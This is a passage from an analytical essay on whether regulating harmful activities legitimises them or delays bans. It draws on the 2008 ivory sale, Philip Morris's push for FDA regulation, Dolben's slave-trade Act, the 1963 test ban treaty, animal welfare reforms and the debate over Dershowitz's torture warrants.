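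In 2015, Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed the same people repeatedly before and after the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. Same-sex marriage is not a harmful activity, but the ruling is a useful test of how a change in the law affects opinion. Public support had already been growing for years, so comparing polls from several years before and after would attribute to the ruling a trend that began without it. Surveying the same people close to the ruling reduces this problem. After the ruling, respondents thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes had not changed.

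This fits McAdams's theory better than Wilson's. Although judges made the ruling, not voters, people treated it as information about what others approved of rather than as moral instruction. But in a separate experiment by Tankard and Paluck, people who were led to expect a favourable ruling became more supportive themselves, so personal views can change along with perceptions of what others approve of. Lane and colleagues warn that, in all studies of this type, the media also debate an issue more when the law changes, and this debate may affect people as much as the law does.

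A change in what people think others accept can still affect how they behave. Someone who dislikes cannabis but thinks all his friends now accept it may stop objecting when they smoke it, and they may then conclude that he accepts it too.

### The ivory sale of 2008

In 1989 governments banned international trade in ivory under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. Some economists later suggested that African countries should sell the tusks they had collected from elephants that died naturally. They argued that buyers would then need less illegal ivory, so its price would fall and poachers would earn less. In July 2008 CITES announced that four southern African countries could hold a single sale to China and Japan. That autumn China bought 62 tons and Japan 45.

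Opponents had warned that a legal sale would remove the stigma from buying ivory. To see how this could outweigh the benefit, suppose shops sell 100 kg of legal ivory to people who would otherwise have bought it from smugglers. The black-market price falls and attracts some buyers back, so poachers might produce only 40 kg less. Now suppose the sale also makes ivory respectable, and new customers want 150 kg of illegal ivory at the old price. Demand for illegal ivory then rises by a net 50 kg, and if poachers respond in the same proportion, they would produce 20 kg more.

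Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, tested this with data from 79 sites in Africa and Asia, where field workers count dead elephants and record the share killed by poachers. They estimate that illegal ivory production jumped by about 66% when CITES announced the sale, and that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%. Hsiang said that he "used to be a big proponent of legalisation" and that this research had changed his views (Save the Elephants, *Legal ivory sale drove dramatic increase in elephant poaching, study shows*).

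The estimate has been controversial. The share of dead elephants killed by poachers can rise without any increase in poaching if fewer elephants die naturally. Growing Chinese wealth could also have raised demand for ivory without any legal sale. Hsiang and Sekar checked both possibilities and found no matching change in natural deaths, in Chinese purchases of other precious materials or in the poaching of other species.

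Fiona Underwood and Robert Burn, statisticians who had worked on the monitoring data, disputed the jump, partly because of how the study combined its sites, which can change the result a lot. If poachers killed one of the two elephants found dead at a small site and 40 of the 200 at a large one, the average of the two sites' shares is 35%, but the share across all the carcasses is only 20%. If poachers had killed both elephants at the small site, the average would rise to 60%, but the overall share would rise only to 21%. Hsiang and Sekar defended their result and kept it in a 2019 revision of their paper, which had not been peer-reviewed.

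There was also only one sale, so anything else that affected ivory across the world in 2008 could have caused a jump at the same time. Checking a list of possible causes can't rule out every other one. The sale very probably failed to reduce poaching by as much as its supporters had hoped, and it may well have increased poaching.

Even if it did, the cause may not have been reduced stigma. Legal ivory also makes smuggling easier, because dealers can pass off illegal tusks as legal ones. Hsiang and Sekar point out that reduced stigma should raise black-market prices by bringing in more buyers, while easier smuggling should lower them by increasing supply. Carcass counts alone can't distinguish the two mechanisms. The timing slightly favours speculation or reduced stigma, because the newly sold ivory did not reach China and Japan until March and April 2009, so smugglers could not have hidden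 their tusks among it in 2008.

A government can try to keep illegal tusks from being sold as legal by marking and tracking the legal ones, but this does nothing to stop people thinking that ivory has become respectable.

### Whether a strict licence can signal danger

A rule is likely to have a large expressive effect when it draws a clear line that people can't cross by accident, and when they learn something from it about what others think. The effect is likely to be small when people see offenders go unpunished or already have firm views. Growth in an activity is not enough to show an expressive effect, since advertising and phone apps also contributed to the growth of sports betting.

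How people interpret a licence also depends on what the rule was before. If the licence replaces a ban, they may reasonably conclude that the government now thinks the activity less bad. If anyone could do the activity before, they may conclude that it is more dangerous than they had realised. A shopper who needs a permit to buy a chemical that used to sit on an open shelf will probably handle it more carefully. McAdams's theory allows for this, because a law can inform people about risks as well as approval.

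None of these studies tested a strict licence directly, but the cash rule in *Law and Norms* comes close. It regulates bringing in cash without banning it, since travellers may bring any amount if they declare large sums. Participants strongly disapproved of carrying just over the declaration threshold without declaring it. The rule had apparently made undeclared cash look suspicious, though the experiment did not measure what people thought of travellers who declared theirs.

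Most people think it irresponsible to drive without a licence and normal to drive with one, although licensed drivers kill many people every year. If other licences work in the same way, strict conditions could increase disapproval of unlicensed people while doing little to discredit licence holders. A hard test and frequent inspections may persuade the public that an activity is dangerous, but also that anyone who passes can be trusted.

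## How regulation changes an industry's standing and the chance of a later ban

When a company passes a government test, customers may think its product is safe, jurors may think it behaved responsibly, and legislators may treat it as a partner. The company also gains a stake in the rules, because it has paid to comply with them and may prefer them to stricter ones. Internal papers made public through lawsuits by American states show that Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, considered these advantages in detail.

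### Why Philip Morris asked for regulation

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed with them that Congress had never given the FDA this power. Soon afterwards Philip Morris began campaigning for Congress to give the FDA that power.

In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone used about 3,000 of the company's documents to find out why it sought regulation. Executives believed that the company's bad name was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to get people to see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate corporation. A company poll that month found that 50% of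 adults had an unfavourable opinion of it, but only 35% did once they knew that it supported FDA regulation. That is a big change for a single fact to produce, though opinions given to a pollster may not last.

Executives also thought some regulation was inevitable and the Republican Congress of 2001 would write milder rules than a later Democratic one. So they may have been comparing a mild law with a harsh one rather than with no law.

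The company wanted the FDA to have limited powers. It opposed letting the agency remove all the nicotine from cigarettes or make them taste unpleasant. It wanted text-only warnings covering a quarter of the packet, and it wanted to keep calling some cigarettes "light". It also insisted on keeping a pre-emption clause from 1965. When a senator's staff drafted a bill that would have repealed the clause, the company's chief lobbyist told them it would do "everything in our power to kill this bill".

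Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) explain in *Compromise or Capitulation?* that when Congress first required health warnings on American cigarettes, it agreed in exchange to stop states and towns from controlling cigarette advertising. The companies accepted a law that looked like a defeat, but it gave them decades of legal protection, partly because the warnings let them tell juries that the smoker had known the risk. Forty-four years after the law passed, the United States had the weakest cigarette warnings in the world.

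Philip Morris also wanted the FDA to judge less harmful cigarettes only by their benefit to each smoker. In the terms used earlier, the agency would look at harm per act and ignore the number of acts. Health campaigners wanted a public-health standard, under which the agency would reject a product if it led more people to smoke or fewer to quit. A cigarette that was 10% less harmful would pass the company's test even if people smoked 20% more cigarettes, although total harm would rise by 8%.

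Philip Morris's pollsters first offered voters two extremes to make the company's own position look moderate. In one poll, 53% agreed that tobacco needed no further regulation, and 41% agreed that the government should regulate the industry nearly out of existence. The pollsters then described a compromise much like the company's plan, and 70% found it acceptable. Executives privately welcomed opposition from other tobacco companies because it made Philip Morris look more reasonable.

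These documents are strong evidence of what the company hoped to gain, but not that it succeeded. When the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering, Philip Morris cited its support for regulation as proof that it had changed. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies anyway and found that their misconduct was likely to continue. An appeals court upheld her ruling in 2009.

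Malone concluded that people should be cautious about any bill "palatable to the world's largest tobacco company", according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). This is sensible advice for reading a bill's clauses, including when AI companies support the bill. But a company can support a law because it expects one that would be worse for it, so its support doesn't prove that the law will do harm.

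### The Tobacco Control Act of 2009

The *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) gave the FDA authority over tobacco. Philip Morris and many public-health groups supported the Act. The table draws on the critical account by Glantz and colleagues.

| | Restricts the industry | Protects the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | The FDA may order reductions | It may not require a reduction to zero |
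| Bans | States and towns may prohibit sales | The FDA may not ban all cigarettes |
| Flavours | The Act bans many, such as strawberry | It exempts menthol unless the FDA acts |
| Advertising | States and towns regain powers they lost in 1965 | Companies can still challenge limits as breaches of free speech |
| Product standards | The FDA may set them | States and towns may not, except for fire safety |
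| New products | Makers need approval before selling them | Products on sale by February 2007 are exempt |

The clause that stops the FDA from banning cigarettes leaves Congress free to ban them and local governments free to ban their sale. Beverly Hills, California, stopped most tobacco sales in 2021. Glantz and colleagues opposed the compromise, but they did not think this clause gave the industry a fundamental long-term advantage. They were more worried that companies would have non-voting seats on the committee that advises the FDA on science. They also expected years of lawsuits, because the FDA must consider whether a rule is technically achievable and whether it would create a black market.

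Congress tried to keep the law from making cigarettes look approved. The Act bars manufacturers from telling consumers anything that could make them think the FDA endorses a product, or that the product is less harmful because the FDA regulates it. Glantz and colleagues doubted that this clause would survive in court, since the US Constitution gives some protection to truthful advertising, and "regulated by the FDA" is true. The clause also can't stop smokers from inferring that a regulated product is approved or less harmful.

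Philip Morris's own polling found that 63% of Americans agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. A few months after the Act passed, Fix, O'Connor and colleagues asked 678 Americans who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day about their own beliefs (*Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*, 2011).

| | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
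| Have you heard of the law? | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| Has the government evaluated your brand? | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Could government rules make smoking less harmful? | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Would regulation suggest that tobacco is more harmful than you think? | 43% | 52% | 5% |

Many smokers thought the government had evaluated their brand, but the Act probably didn't cause this belief. Most of them had never heard of the Act, and none of its specific measures had taken effect. They may have assumed that somebody checks whatever shops are allowed to sell. If so, leaving cigarettes unregulated would not have prevented the mistake.

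The last row supports the idea that rules can signal danger, since more smokers said regulation would make tobacco seem more harmful than said rules could make smoking safer. The wording may partly explain the contrast with Philip Morris's 63%, because the company asked what regulation would lead "people" to believe, and respondents may think others are easier to fool than they are themselves. Fix and colleagues surveyed smokers only once after the Act passed, so they can't show whether it later changed anyone's mind.

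People who misunderstand what a regulator's approval means may still not want the product. The FDA has authorised some e-cigarettes. In *Perceptions of FDA-authorized e-cigarettes and use interest among young adults*, many participants who didn't use tobacco were confused about what authorisation meant, but they had little interest in trying the products. They disliked the design and tobacco flavours, and most didn't want any e-cigarette.

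The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 11% in 2023. It had already been falling for decades, so the Act may have contributed little. But the trend is hard to reconcile with the fear that FDA regulation would make smoking respectable again. There is stronger evidence for the legal protections, which are written in the statute.

### Whether a partial rule delays a ban

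Even a rule that gives companies no new protection could help them by making voters lose interest. Murray Edelman, an American political scientist, described how this might happen in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). Most people worry about a danger only vaguely, and they aren't organised. When a legislature passes a law against it, they feel reassured that somebody is in charge and stop paying attention. The industry keeps paying attention because its income is at stake. It bargains with the regulator over what the law will mean in practice, and gets most of what it wanted.

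A partial rule could also make a ban easier. To enforce it, the government has to hire inspectors, who could later enforce a ban. Companies may have to keep records, which campaigners can use to prove the harm. And once legislators have accepted that they may interfere with a trade, companies can no longer argue that it is none of the government's business. A rule's failure can also help bring about a ban, as when governments stopped commercial whaling after their quotas had failed to protect whales.

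A rule could greatly reduce an activity's annual harm but also greatly delay a ban, so its net effect depends on the length of the delay. Suppose an activity does 100 units of harm a year and the government would ban it in ten years if it were left unregulated. Without the rule, total harm before the ban is 1,000 units. If the rule cuts annual harm by 30% but delays the ban by three years, the total falls to 70 × 13 = 910 units. If it delays the ban by five years, the total rises to 70 × 15 = 1,050 units.

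More generally, let T be the number of years until the ban would have come without the rule, d the delay and s the share by which the rule cuts annual harm. The rule reduces total harm only if (1 − s)(T + d) < T, or

d / T < s / (1 − s)

This is the earlier break-even rule, with the delay to a ban replacing growth in the number of acts. It assumes that a ban ends the harm completely and that one will eventually come, since regulation cannot delay a ban that was never likely.

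### Dolben's Act

In 1788 the British campaign against the slave trade had just begun. Sir William Dolben, an MP, visited a ship on the Thames that was preparing for a slaving voyage, and then introduced a bill to limit how many people such ships could carry. He opposed the trade but did not propose abolishing it then.

The *Regulated Slave Trade Act*, or Dolben's Act, let a British ship carry five enslaved people for every three tons of its size up to 201 tons, and one for each additional ton. A ship of 320 tons could therefore carry 335 + 119 = 454 people, which The American Yawp's *Print of the Slave Ship Brookes* gives as the limit for a ship called the Brookes. Each man had a space six feet long and one foot four inches wide. A slave trader alleged that the ship had carried more than 600 people before the Act.

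Abolitionists disagreed about the bill. Olaudah Equiano, a writer who had been enslaved, supported it. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, feared it would establish the idea that the trade was acceptable in principle and only needed better rules. John Hamilton, another MP, said the Commons would for the first time "sanction that most abominable traffic". Stansfeld made the same objection to the Contagious Diseases Acts a century later.

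Unlike Philip Morris, the slave traders opposed regulation. Lord Penrhyn, an MP for Liverpool, the main slaving port, argued that captains already had every reason to keep their captives alive, because they made their money by selling them. The traders gave no sign that they expected the Act to make their business more respectable.

Deaths fell on British ships in the 1790s but not on Dutch ships, which the Act did not cover. Historians disagree about whether the Act caused the fall. Solar and Duquette (2017), in *Ship Crowding and Slave Mortality*, found that the standard database had recorded many ships' sizes wrongly, which made it hard to tell how crowded they were. Using corrected sizes, they found that each extra captive per ton on a British ship was associated with a death rate about three percentage points higher, or about nine more deaths on a ship carrying 300 people.

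They then split the British voyages at 1788. Crowding was clearly linked to deaths on the 629 voyages before the Act, but the link was not statistically significant on the 387 voyages after it. They conclude that the Act probably stopped the worst overcrowding. This conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the estimate for the later period is so imprecise that crowding could have been as deadly as before, and a limit on crowding leaves less variation to study.

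*New Evidence on the Causes of Slave and Crew Mortality* (1986), by contrast, used journals that ships' surgeons kept in the 1790s and found that crowding affected health, but that the 1788 Act's limits on numbers did little to reduce deaths. The economist Richard Jensen notes that the Act also required ships to carry a surgeon and paid bonuses to captains and surgeons. More owners were also covering their hulls with copper, which made voyages faster and, according to research that Solar and Duquette cite, less deadly. The Act as a whole probably saved lives, but its limit on numbers may not have been the main reason.

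Public opposition to the slave trade grew after the Act, which is the opposite of what Edelman's theory would predict. Campaigners sent Parliament about 100 petitions against the trade in 1788 and 519 in 1792. In 1792 the Commons also voted to abolish the trade gradually, though the House of Lords blocked the plan.

The Act also gave abolitionists some of their best material. Their diagram of the Brookes, with rows of bodies packed side by side, shows the ship loaded as the new law allowed, so nobody could dismiss it as a picture of one unusually cruel captain. The Act required ships' surgeons to record every death and its cause. Parliament had to renew the Act almost every year until 1799, which gave Dolben regular chances to speak against the trade.

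Parliament banned the trade in 1807. War with France and a slave revolution in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had changed British politics by then, so nobody can say whether the earlier Act regulating the trade brought abolition forward or held it back. Most of the harm of the slave trade came from enslaving people, which the Act did nothing to prevent. Suppose that saving lives at sea reduced the total harm by 5%. The remaining 19 years of trade would then have done as much harm as 18.05 years without regulation. By the break-even rule, the Act would have done more harm than good if it delayed abolition by even a year.

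### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In the 1950s, American and Soviet nuclear tests spread radioactive material around the world. Scientists found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, which collects in bones. Protesters in many countries demanded an end to testing.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests but couldn't agree on inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. In early 1963 they asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet government offered no more than three. That August the three countries settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, and left underground tests legal.

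Governments had carried out about 600 nuclear tests by the end of 1963, or some 32 a year. Over the next 33 years they carried out more than 1,400, or at least 42 a year. The treaty appears to have made each test safer, while the number of tests per year grew by about a third. Under the break-even rule, that growth would cancel the benefit only if the treaty had cut fallout per test by less than a quarter. It cut fallout by far more, because an underground test traps most of its radioactive material in the rock. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

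The treaty probably didn't cause the growth in testing. The earlier average includes years when few countries had bombs, and the year with the most tests was 1962, before the treaty. But to win American military leaders' support for the treaty, President Kennedy promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests.

Public concern then fell sharply. Paul Boyer, a historian of the nuclear age, reported that 64% of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by 1964. This case fits Edelman's theory much better than the slave trade does, because governments kept developing new warheads through underground tests while far fewer people marched in protest.

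But some of the relief was justified. A mother who had protested against strontium in her children's milk got what she wanted. The treaty falsely reassured only people worried about nuclear war, if they believed it had done much to prevent one. The Cuban missile crisis had also ended peacefully in 1962, and the Vietnam War soon gave protesters a more urgent cause.

The partial treaty also set a precedent for pursuing a complete ban, because its preamble committed the parties to seek an end to all test explosions. In 1991 some of its members held a conference to try to extend it to all tests, but the United States opposed the change. Countries agreed on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, 33 years after the partial treaty, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

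Without the 1963 treaty, the next few years would more likely have brought further testing in the atmosphere than a ban on all tests. Public anger about fallout might have forced governments to accept a full ban, but their disagreement over inspections had nothing to do with a lack of public pressure.

### Reforming farms or abolishing them

Animal advocates have the same disagreement. Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, thinks people should not use animals at all. In *Rain Without Thunder* (1996), he argued that welfare reforms, such as larger cages for hens, will not lead to the end of animal use.

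Francione gives two main reasons. Because the law treats animals as property, legislators will usually accept only reforms that cost the animals' owners little. And consumers who hear that farmers now treat animals humanely feel more comfortable eating them. If he is right about the second point, a campaign for larger cages might help each hen a little but lead people to buy more eggs. He would also object on moral grounds to asking for a kinder form of something he considers unjust.

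Robert Garner, a British political theorist, debated the abolitionist Gary Francione in *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010). Defenders of reform such as Garner argue that billions of animals are suffering now and that very few voters would support abolition. They also think that people who accept that a hen's suffering matters will more readily accept further restrictions. In their view, refusing to improve hens' cages would leave the hens worse off without bringing abolition any closer.

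Some reforms have ended an industry. In the 1990s Sweden required fur farmers to let foxes dig and mix with other foxes. Farmers could not do this profitably, so fox farming there ended. Germany later set such demanding standards for mink that its last fur farm closed in 2019. These cases count against Francione's view that legislators will accept only cheap reforms. But fur is a luxury that few people buy. A government that made eggs or chicken unaffordable would face much more opposition.

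Researchers have tested the claim about consumers' comfort. Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022) randomly assigned American adults to read about current farming practices, welfare reforms or an unrelated subject. Reading about current practices made people somewhat more opposed to animal farming, and the researchers found no clear evidence that reading about reforms made people complacent. In an earlier study, the economists Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk found that when the media paid more attention to animal welfare, American demand for pork and poultry fell slightly and shoppers spent the money on food other than meat.

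Francione worries about the effect of seeing "free-range" on every egg box for twenty years, and reading a short text once can't reproduce that. News about animal welfare includes undercover films of terrible conditions as well as reports of reforms, and the films may put people off meat even if the reforms reassure them. The two results are evidence against a large, immediate increase in complacency, but complacency could still be growing slowly.

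### Evidence about a history nobody can observe

These cases can disprove sweeping claims. Parliament abolished the slave trade 19 years after regulating it through Dolben's Act of 1788, so regulating an activity doesn't always prevent a ban. The history of nuclear testing shows that a partial ban doesn't always lead quickly to a complete one. But no single case can show whether or for how long a reform delayed a ban, because we can't observe what would have happened without the reform.

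Comparing many places would help, but it might not show whether regulation leads to bans. Suppose that ten countries regulate fur farms and six of them later ban fur farming, while only two of ten countries without such regulation do. Regulation might have made the bans more likely, or the ten countries may have regulated the farms because their voters already cared more about animals. Those voters might have won bans sooner without the regulation.

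The steps through which a reform is supposed to work are easier to check. If rules relieve pressure for a ban, there should be fewer petitions, donations and marches after a reform, even where the harm continues. If rules prepare for a ban, campaigners should use the records that the rules create, and inspectors should be able to enforce stricter rules. By these criteria, Dolben's Act looks more like preparation, while the test ban treaty shows signs of both effects.

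The risk that regulation will delay a ban also depends on how close the ban was. In 1788 Parliament was not ready to abolish the slave trade, and in 1963 the nuclear powers could not agree on inspections, so the reformers probably gave up little by accepting weaker measures. Glantz and colleagues thought tobacco campaigners gave up more in 2009. The campaigners had negotiated the main terms of the Act years earlier, when they expected Republicans to stay in power. By the time it passed, a more sympathetic president was in office and the courts had ruled that the companies had engaged in racketeering, but the campaigners kept the terms they had already negotiated.

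## Whether permitting a wrong makes the state party to it

John Hamilton objected that Dolben's bill would "sanction" the slave trade. His objection implied that a legislature that regulates a wrong shares the blame for it, however many lives the regulation saves.

Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this question most directly in the case of torture. International law forbids torture without exception, but many governments use it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Alan Dershowitz, a law professor at Harvard, proposed requiring American interrogators to get a warrant, preferably from a judge, before torturing anyone.

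### The argument for torture warrants

Dershowitz had the idea of requiring a judge's approval for rough interrogation in Israel in the late 1980s. The security service there was putting sacks over suspects' heads, playing loud noise at them and shaking them. When he condemned this in lectures, people asked him about the "ticking bomb", an imagined case in which a captured terrorist knows where a bomb is and won't say. Dershowitz (2004), in *Tortured Reasoning*, recalls realising that Israelis were using this very rare case to justify a pervasive system of rough interrogation. He horrified the judges by asking why Israelis didn't restrict the practice to that case and make a judge approve it first.

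He says he opposes torture and wants less of it. His argument has five premises:

1. Democracies already torture suspects in secret, and would certainly do so to prevent a mass attack.
2. If torture will happen anyway, the useful question is whether officials should do it in secret or under rules.
3. A warrant adds a stage of review, so there would be less torture and it would be milder.
4. A warrant records who approved the torture, so voters and courts can hold that person responsible.
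5. A warrant gives torture some legitimacy, but secret lawbreaking by the government is worse.

Dershowitz concludes that the state should require warrants for torture, and he applies the same reasoning to other abuses. When William Schulz, the head of Amnesty International USA, asked whether he would also support warrants for prisoner rape, Dershowitz answered "a heuristic yes", if requiring warrants would bring it under judicial control.

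He was right that the United States was mistreating prisoners. In 2003 the New York Times reported that American interrogators were chaining naked prisoners' hands to the ceiling. But how much torture will happen "anyway" depends on how hard a government tries to stop it. American police once routinely beat confessions out of suspects. *Torture and Positive Law* (Waldron, 2004) cites a presidential commission that found this practice almost non-existent by 1967. Changes in police training and discipline had curbed the beatings without any need to license them.

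The ticking-bomb case is also a poor guide to real interrogations, because it assumes that the interrogators know they have the right person. *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz* (Scarry, 2004) reports that in the two and a half years after September 2001, the United States detained 5,000 foreigners as suspected terrorists without access to lawyers. It charged three of them with terrorism-related offences, and courts acquitted two of those. Some of the others might have known something useful, but a judge who trusted the government's suspicions would have approved the torture of many people who knew nothing. Dershowitz replies that versions of the ticking-bomb case have occurred in Israel, Germany, the Philippines and the United States. Not every such story is reliable, though. *Dershowitz and the “Ticking Time-Bomb” Fantasy* (Opinio Juris, 2008) describes a speaker who told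 Harvard law students an untrue story about a suspect who asked to sleep before he talked, and an embassy that was destroyed the next day.

### Whether warrants would replace secret torture or add to it

In *The Torture Warrant*, Dershowitz (2004) says he can't see how warrants could increase torture, since they only add another check. He would be right if everyone who applied for a warrant would otherwise have tortured in secret. But interrogators who would never torture illegally might apply for a warrant, and those who already torture in secret might not bother to apply.

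Torture warrants reduce the total amount of torture only if secret cases fall by more than the number of warrants issued. Suppose interrogators secretly torture 100 people a year, and judges then begin to approve 30 cases a year. If secret cases fall to 50, the total falls to 80, but if they fall only to 90, the total rises to 120.

Dershowitz thinks requiring warrants would greatly reduce secret torture. At Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, soldiers beat and sexually humiliated prisoners. He believes their superiors had hinted that they should do whatever got results. If only written permission counted, he argues, soldiers couldn't use a hint as a defence, and few senior officials would sign an order for the abuse shown in the photographs. Waldron calls this "staggering optimism". He quotes the legal scholar Seth Kreimer, who argues that an official willing to defy a total ban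 would be equally willing to defy a judge who refused a warrant.

Surveillance is the best available comparison. In the early 1960s the attorney general could approve a national-security wiretap without a judge, which let the Kennedy administration tap Martin Luther King's phones on flimsy grounds. Dershowitz says no judge would allow that now. He also cites Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the authorities detained before the September 2001 attacks after he aroused suspicion at a flying school. Government lawyers didn't ask for a national-security warrant because they expected a judge to refuse. Scarry points out that the court that issues such warrants had refused only one of about 25,000 requests in 25 years. Dershowitz's answer is that a warrant requirement can work by discouraging weak requests, as it did with Moussaoui. This is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the refusal rate whether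 the court is strict or merely compliant.

Neither side has direct evidence, because no modern democracy has tried torture warrants. Dershowitz says he would reconsider his proposal if warrants increased torture.

His claim about openness has some support from Israel. In 1987 an official inquiry, the Landau Commission, publicly defended rough interrogation on the legal ground of "necessity". Dershowitz argues that this openness enabled the Supreme Court to confront the practice and outlaw it in 1999. But the security service continued the practice for those 12 years with the backing of an official report. Richard Posner, an American judge, predicted a similar result from warrants: "Having been regularized, the practice will become regular."

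### The ban as an archetype

Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks torture warrants would damage the law as well as the people tortured. He calls the ban on torture a "legal archetype", a rule that also stands for the principle behind a whole area of law. Habeas corpus, for example, lets a prisoner challenge his detention before a judge, and it also stands for the law's general opposition to arbitrary imprisonment. Waldron thinks the ban on torture stands for the principle that the law may use force but must not be brutal.

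Judges also apply the principle that the law rejects brutality in cases that don't involve torture. In *Rochin v. California* (1952), police had a doctor force an emetic into a suspect's stomach to bring up the morphine capsules he had swallowed. The US Supreme Court rejected these methods as "too close to the rack and the screw". Dershowitz has suggested a sterilised needle under the fingernails as a form of non-lethal torture. If judges could approve that, a lawyer defending the police in a case like Rochin's could say that the law sometimes allows worse. Waldron accepts that a legislature could validly pass a law allowing this, but argues that judges could then no longer say that the law rejects brutality, only that it usually does.

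This is partly a prediction, and judges may be better at containing exceptions than Waldron expects. The United States executes people, but its courts still hold that a punishment must not involve torture. But Waldron notes that Dershowitz relies heavily on Americans' acceptance of the death penalty when he argues that they should take non-lethal torture seriously, which would mean that one exception is already helping to justify another.

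The argument also applies to few activities. Hardly anyone's faith in the law depends on the ban on unlicensed bookmaking, so a state could license bookmakers without giving up a principle of this kind.

### Answering for it afterwards

Another reply to Dershowitz is that the ban on torture should have no exceptions, and that an official who breaks it in an emergency should defend himself before a jury. Scarry, a literary scholar who has written a book on pain, points out that people who imagine an interrogator brave enough to torture to save a city never imagine him brave enough to go to prison for it. The risk of prison also tests how sure he is that the prisoner knows where the bomb is. If he wouldn't stake his own freedom on it, he isn't sure enough to torture him. A warrant would remove that test by promising him immunity in advance.

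Dershowitz calls this naive. He says no prosecutor would charge a torturer who turned out to be right, even on weak evidence, while a jury might convict one who turned out to be wrong despite good evidence. A Florida case he cites supports him. Police choked a kidnapper and twisted his arm until he told them where his victim was. They faced no charges, and in 1984 a federal appeals court called them "a group of concerned officers acting in a reasonable manner".

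But prosecutions do happen. In 2002 the deputy police chief of Frankfurt had an officer threaten a kidnapper with severe pain in order to find an 11-year-old boy. The kidnapper revealed where the boy was, but the boy was already dead. A German court convicted both policemen but gave them only suspended fines. The convictions kept such threats illegal, but so light a penalty may not deter the next officer.

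Israel's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 1999. It ruled that necessity could not give interrogators authority to use physical force, but left them free to plead necessity if prosecuted. Dershowitz thinks it unfair to make interrogators guess what a court will decide. In 2006 he suggested that the president should sign a warrant saying, "I'm taking responsibility for breaking the law" (WQCS 2006). Such a warrant is closer to a confession than a permit, and it would meet much of Scarry's objection if the president could really go to prison for signing it.

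### Humane war

People have had a similar dispute about war for centuries. Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, argues in *Humane* (2021) that efforts to make war less cruel have helped make it more common and longer, according to the Modern War Institute's *Samuel Moyn, Humane*. If an army kills fewer civilians, voters may be less eager to bring it home. As with a rule that delays a ban, stricter rules that halve a war's annual deaths increase its total deaths if they make it last more than twice as long.

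The historian Michael Brenes, writing in Tocqueville 21's *Book Forum 4:3 — Humane (Samuel Moyn)* (2021), thinks Moyn has shown that "well-intentioned reformers" bear responsibility for legitimising endless war. History News Network's *Not Humane, Just Invisible* agrees that drones have weakened opposition to war, but argues that they did so mainly by reducing American casualties. If that is right, Americans might have tolerated the drone wars for just as long under looser rules about civilians. The National Interest's *How Humane Wars are Inhumane* objects that, on Moyn's own account, the United States had no peace to abandon after Vietnam, because it kept intervening in Central America. Moyn's causal claim is hard to establish because American casualties fell over roughly the same period as concern for foreign civilians grew, which makes their effects difficult to separate.

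The laws of war also differ from a torture warrant. They bind both sides whether or not the war is legal, so an army that treats its prisoners well may still be fighting an illegal war. But Moyn argues that when Americans first codified these laws, during their Civil War, they were more interested in empowering the army to take harsh measures than in restraining it (Providence, 2021).

### Authorising, tolerating and limiting

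A state can authorise a wrong, tolerate it, or limit it without giving anyone a right to do it. A parent who suspects his 16-year-old son drinks has the same choices. He can allow the boy two beers on Saturdays, pretend not to notice the empty bottles, or forbid drinking but tell him that if he ever does drink, he must phone for a lift instead of driving.

Authorising an act makes the state a party to it. Under Dershowitz's scheme, a judge would consider a particular prisoner and permit an interrogator to hurt him, which the interrogator could not lawfully do without the judge's decision.

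Dershowitz is right that a government that tolerates torture by its own employees is no less culpable than one that issues warrants for it. Posner wanted to keep the ban but have everyone understand that officials wouldn't enforce it in extreme circumstances. A government that follows this advice is still torturing people, and it is also hiding the fact. Tolerating a private wrong can be different, because a state that fails to catch every drug dealer may lack the means to do so.

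A state can limit a wrong without becoming party to it. A law that makes police film every interrogation will probably reduce torture without permitting any. In 2003 the US Congress passed a law that required the government to collect figures on prison rape and led to national standards for preventing it. Dershowitz's choice between warrants and secrecy therefore leaves out a third option, in which the state keeps records and holds people responsible without giving permission.

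A useful test of whether a rule authorises an act or only limits it is whether someone who obeys the rule can still be punished for the act. If police are required to film themselves, an officer who films himself beating a suspect can still go to prison, so the rule only limits him. A valid warrant authorises an interrogator because it protects him from punishment. The laws of war do both, since a soldier who follows them generally can't be prosecuted for killing enemy soldiers, but his government can still be condemned for starting the war. Dolben's Act left the slave trade legal, but it had been legal before, and Britain was already a party to it. The Act withdrew Britain's permission for the worst overcrowding on slave ships.

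### What each side must accept

Limits without permission may reduce harm less than a licence would. Suppose interrogators secretly torture 100 prisoners a year. Filming and inspections would cut this to 80, and judges' warrants for torture would cut it to 40. If the state refused to issue warrants, 40 more people a year would be tortured, and they could fairly object that it had put a judge's clean conscience above their pain.

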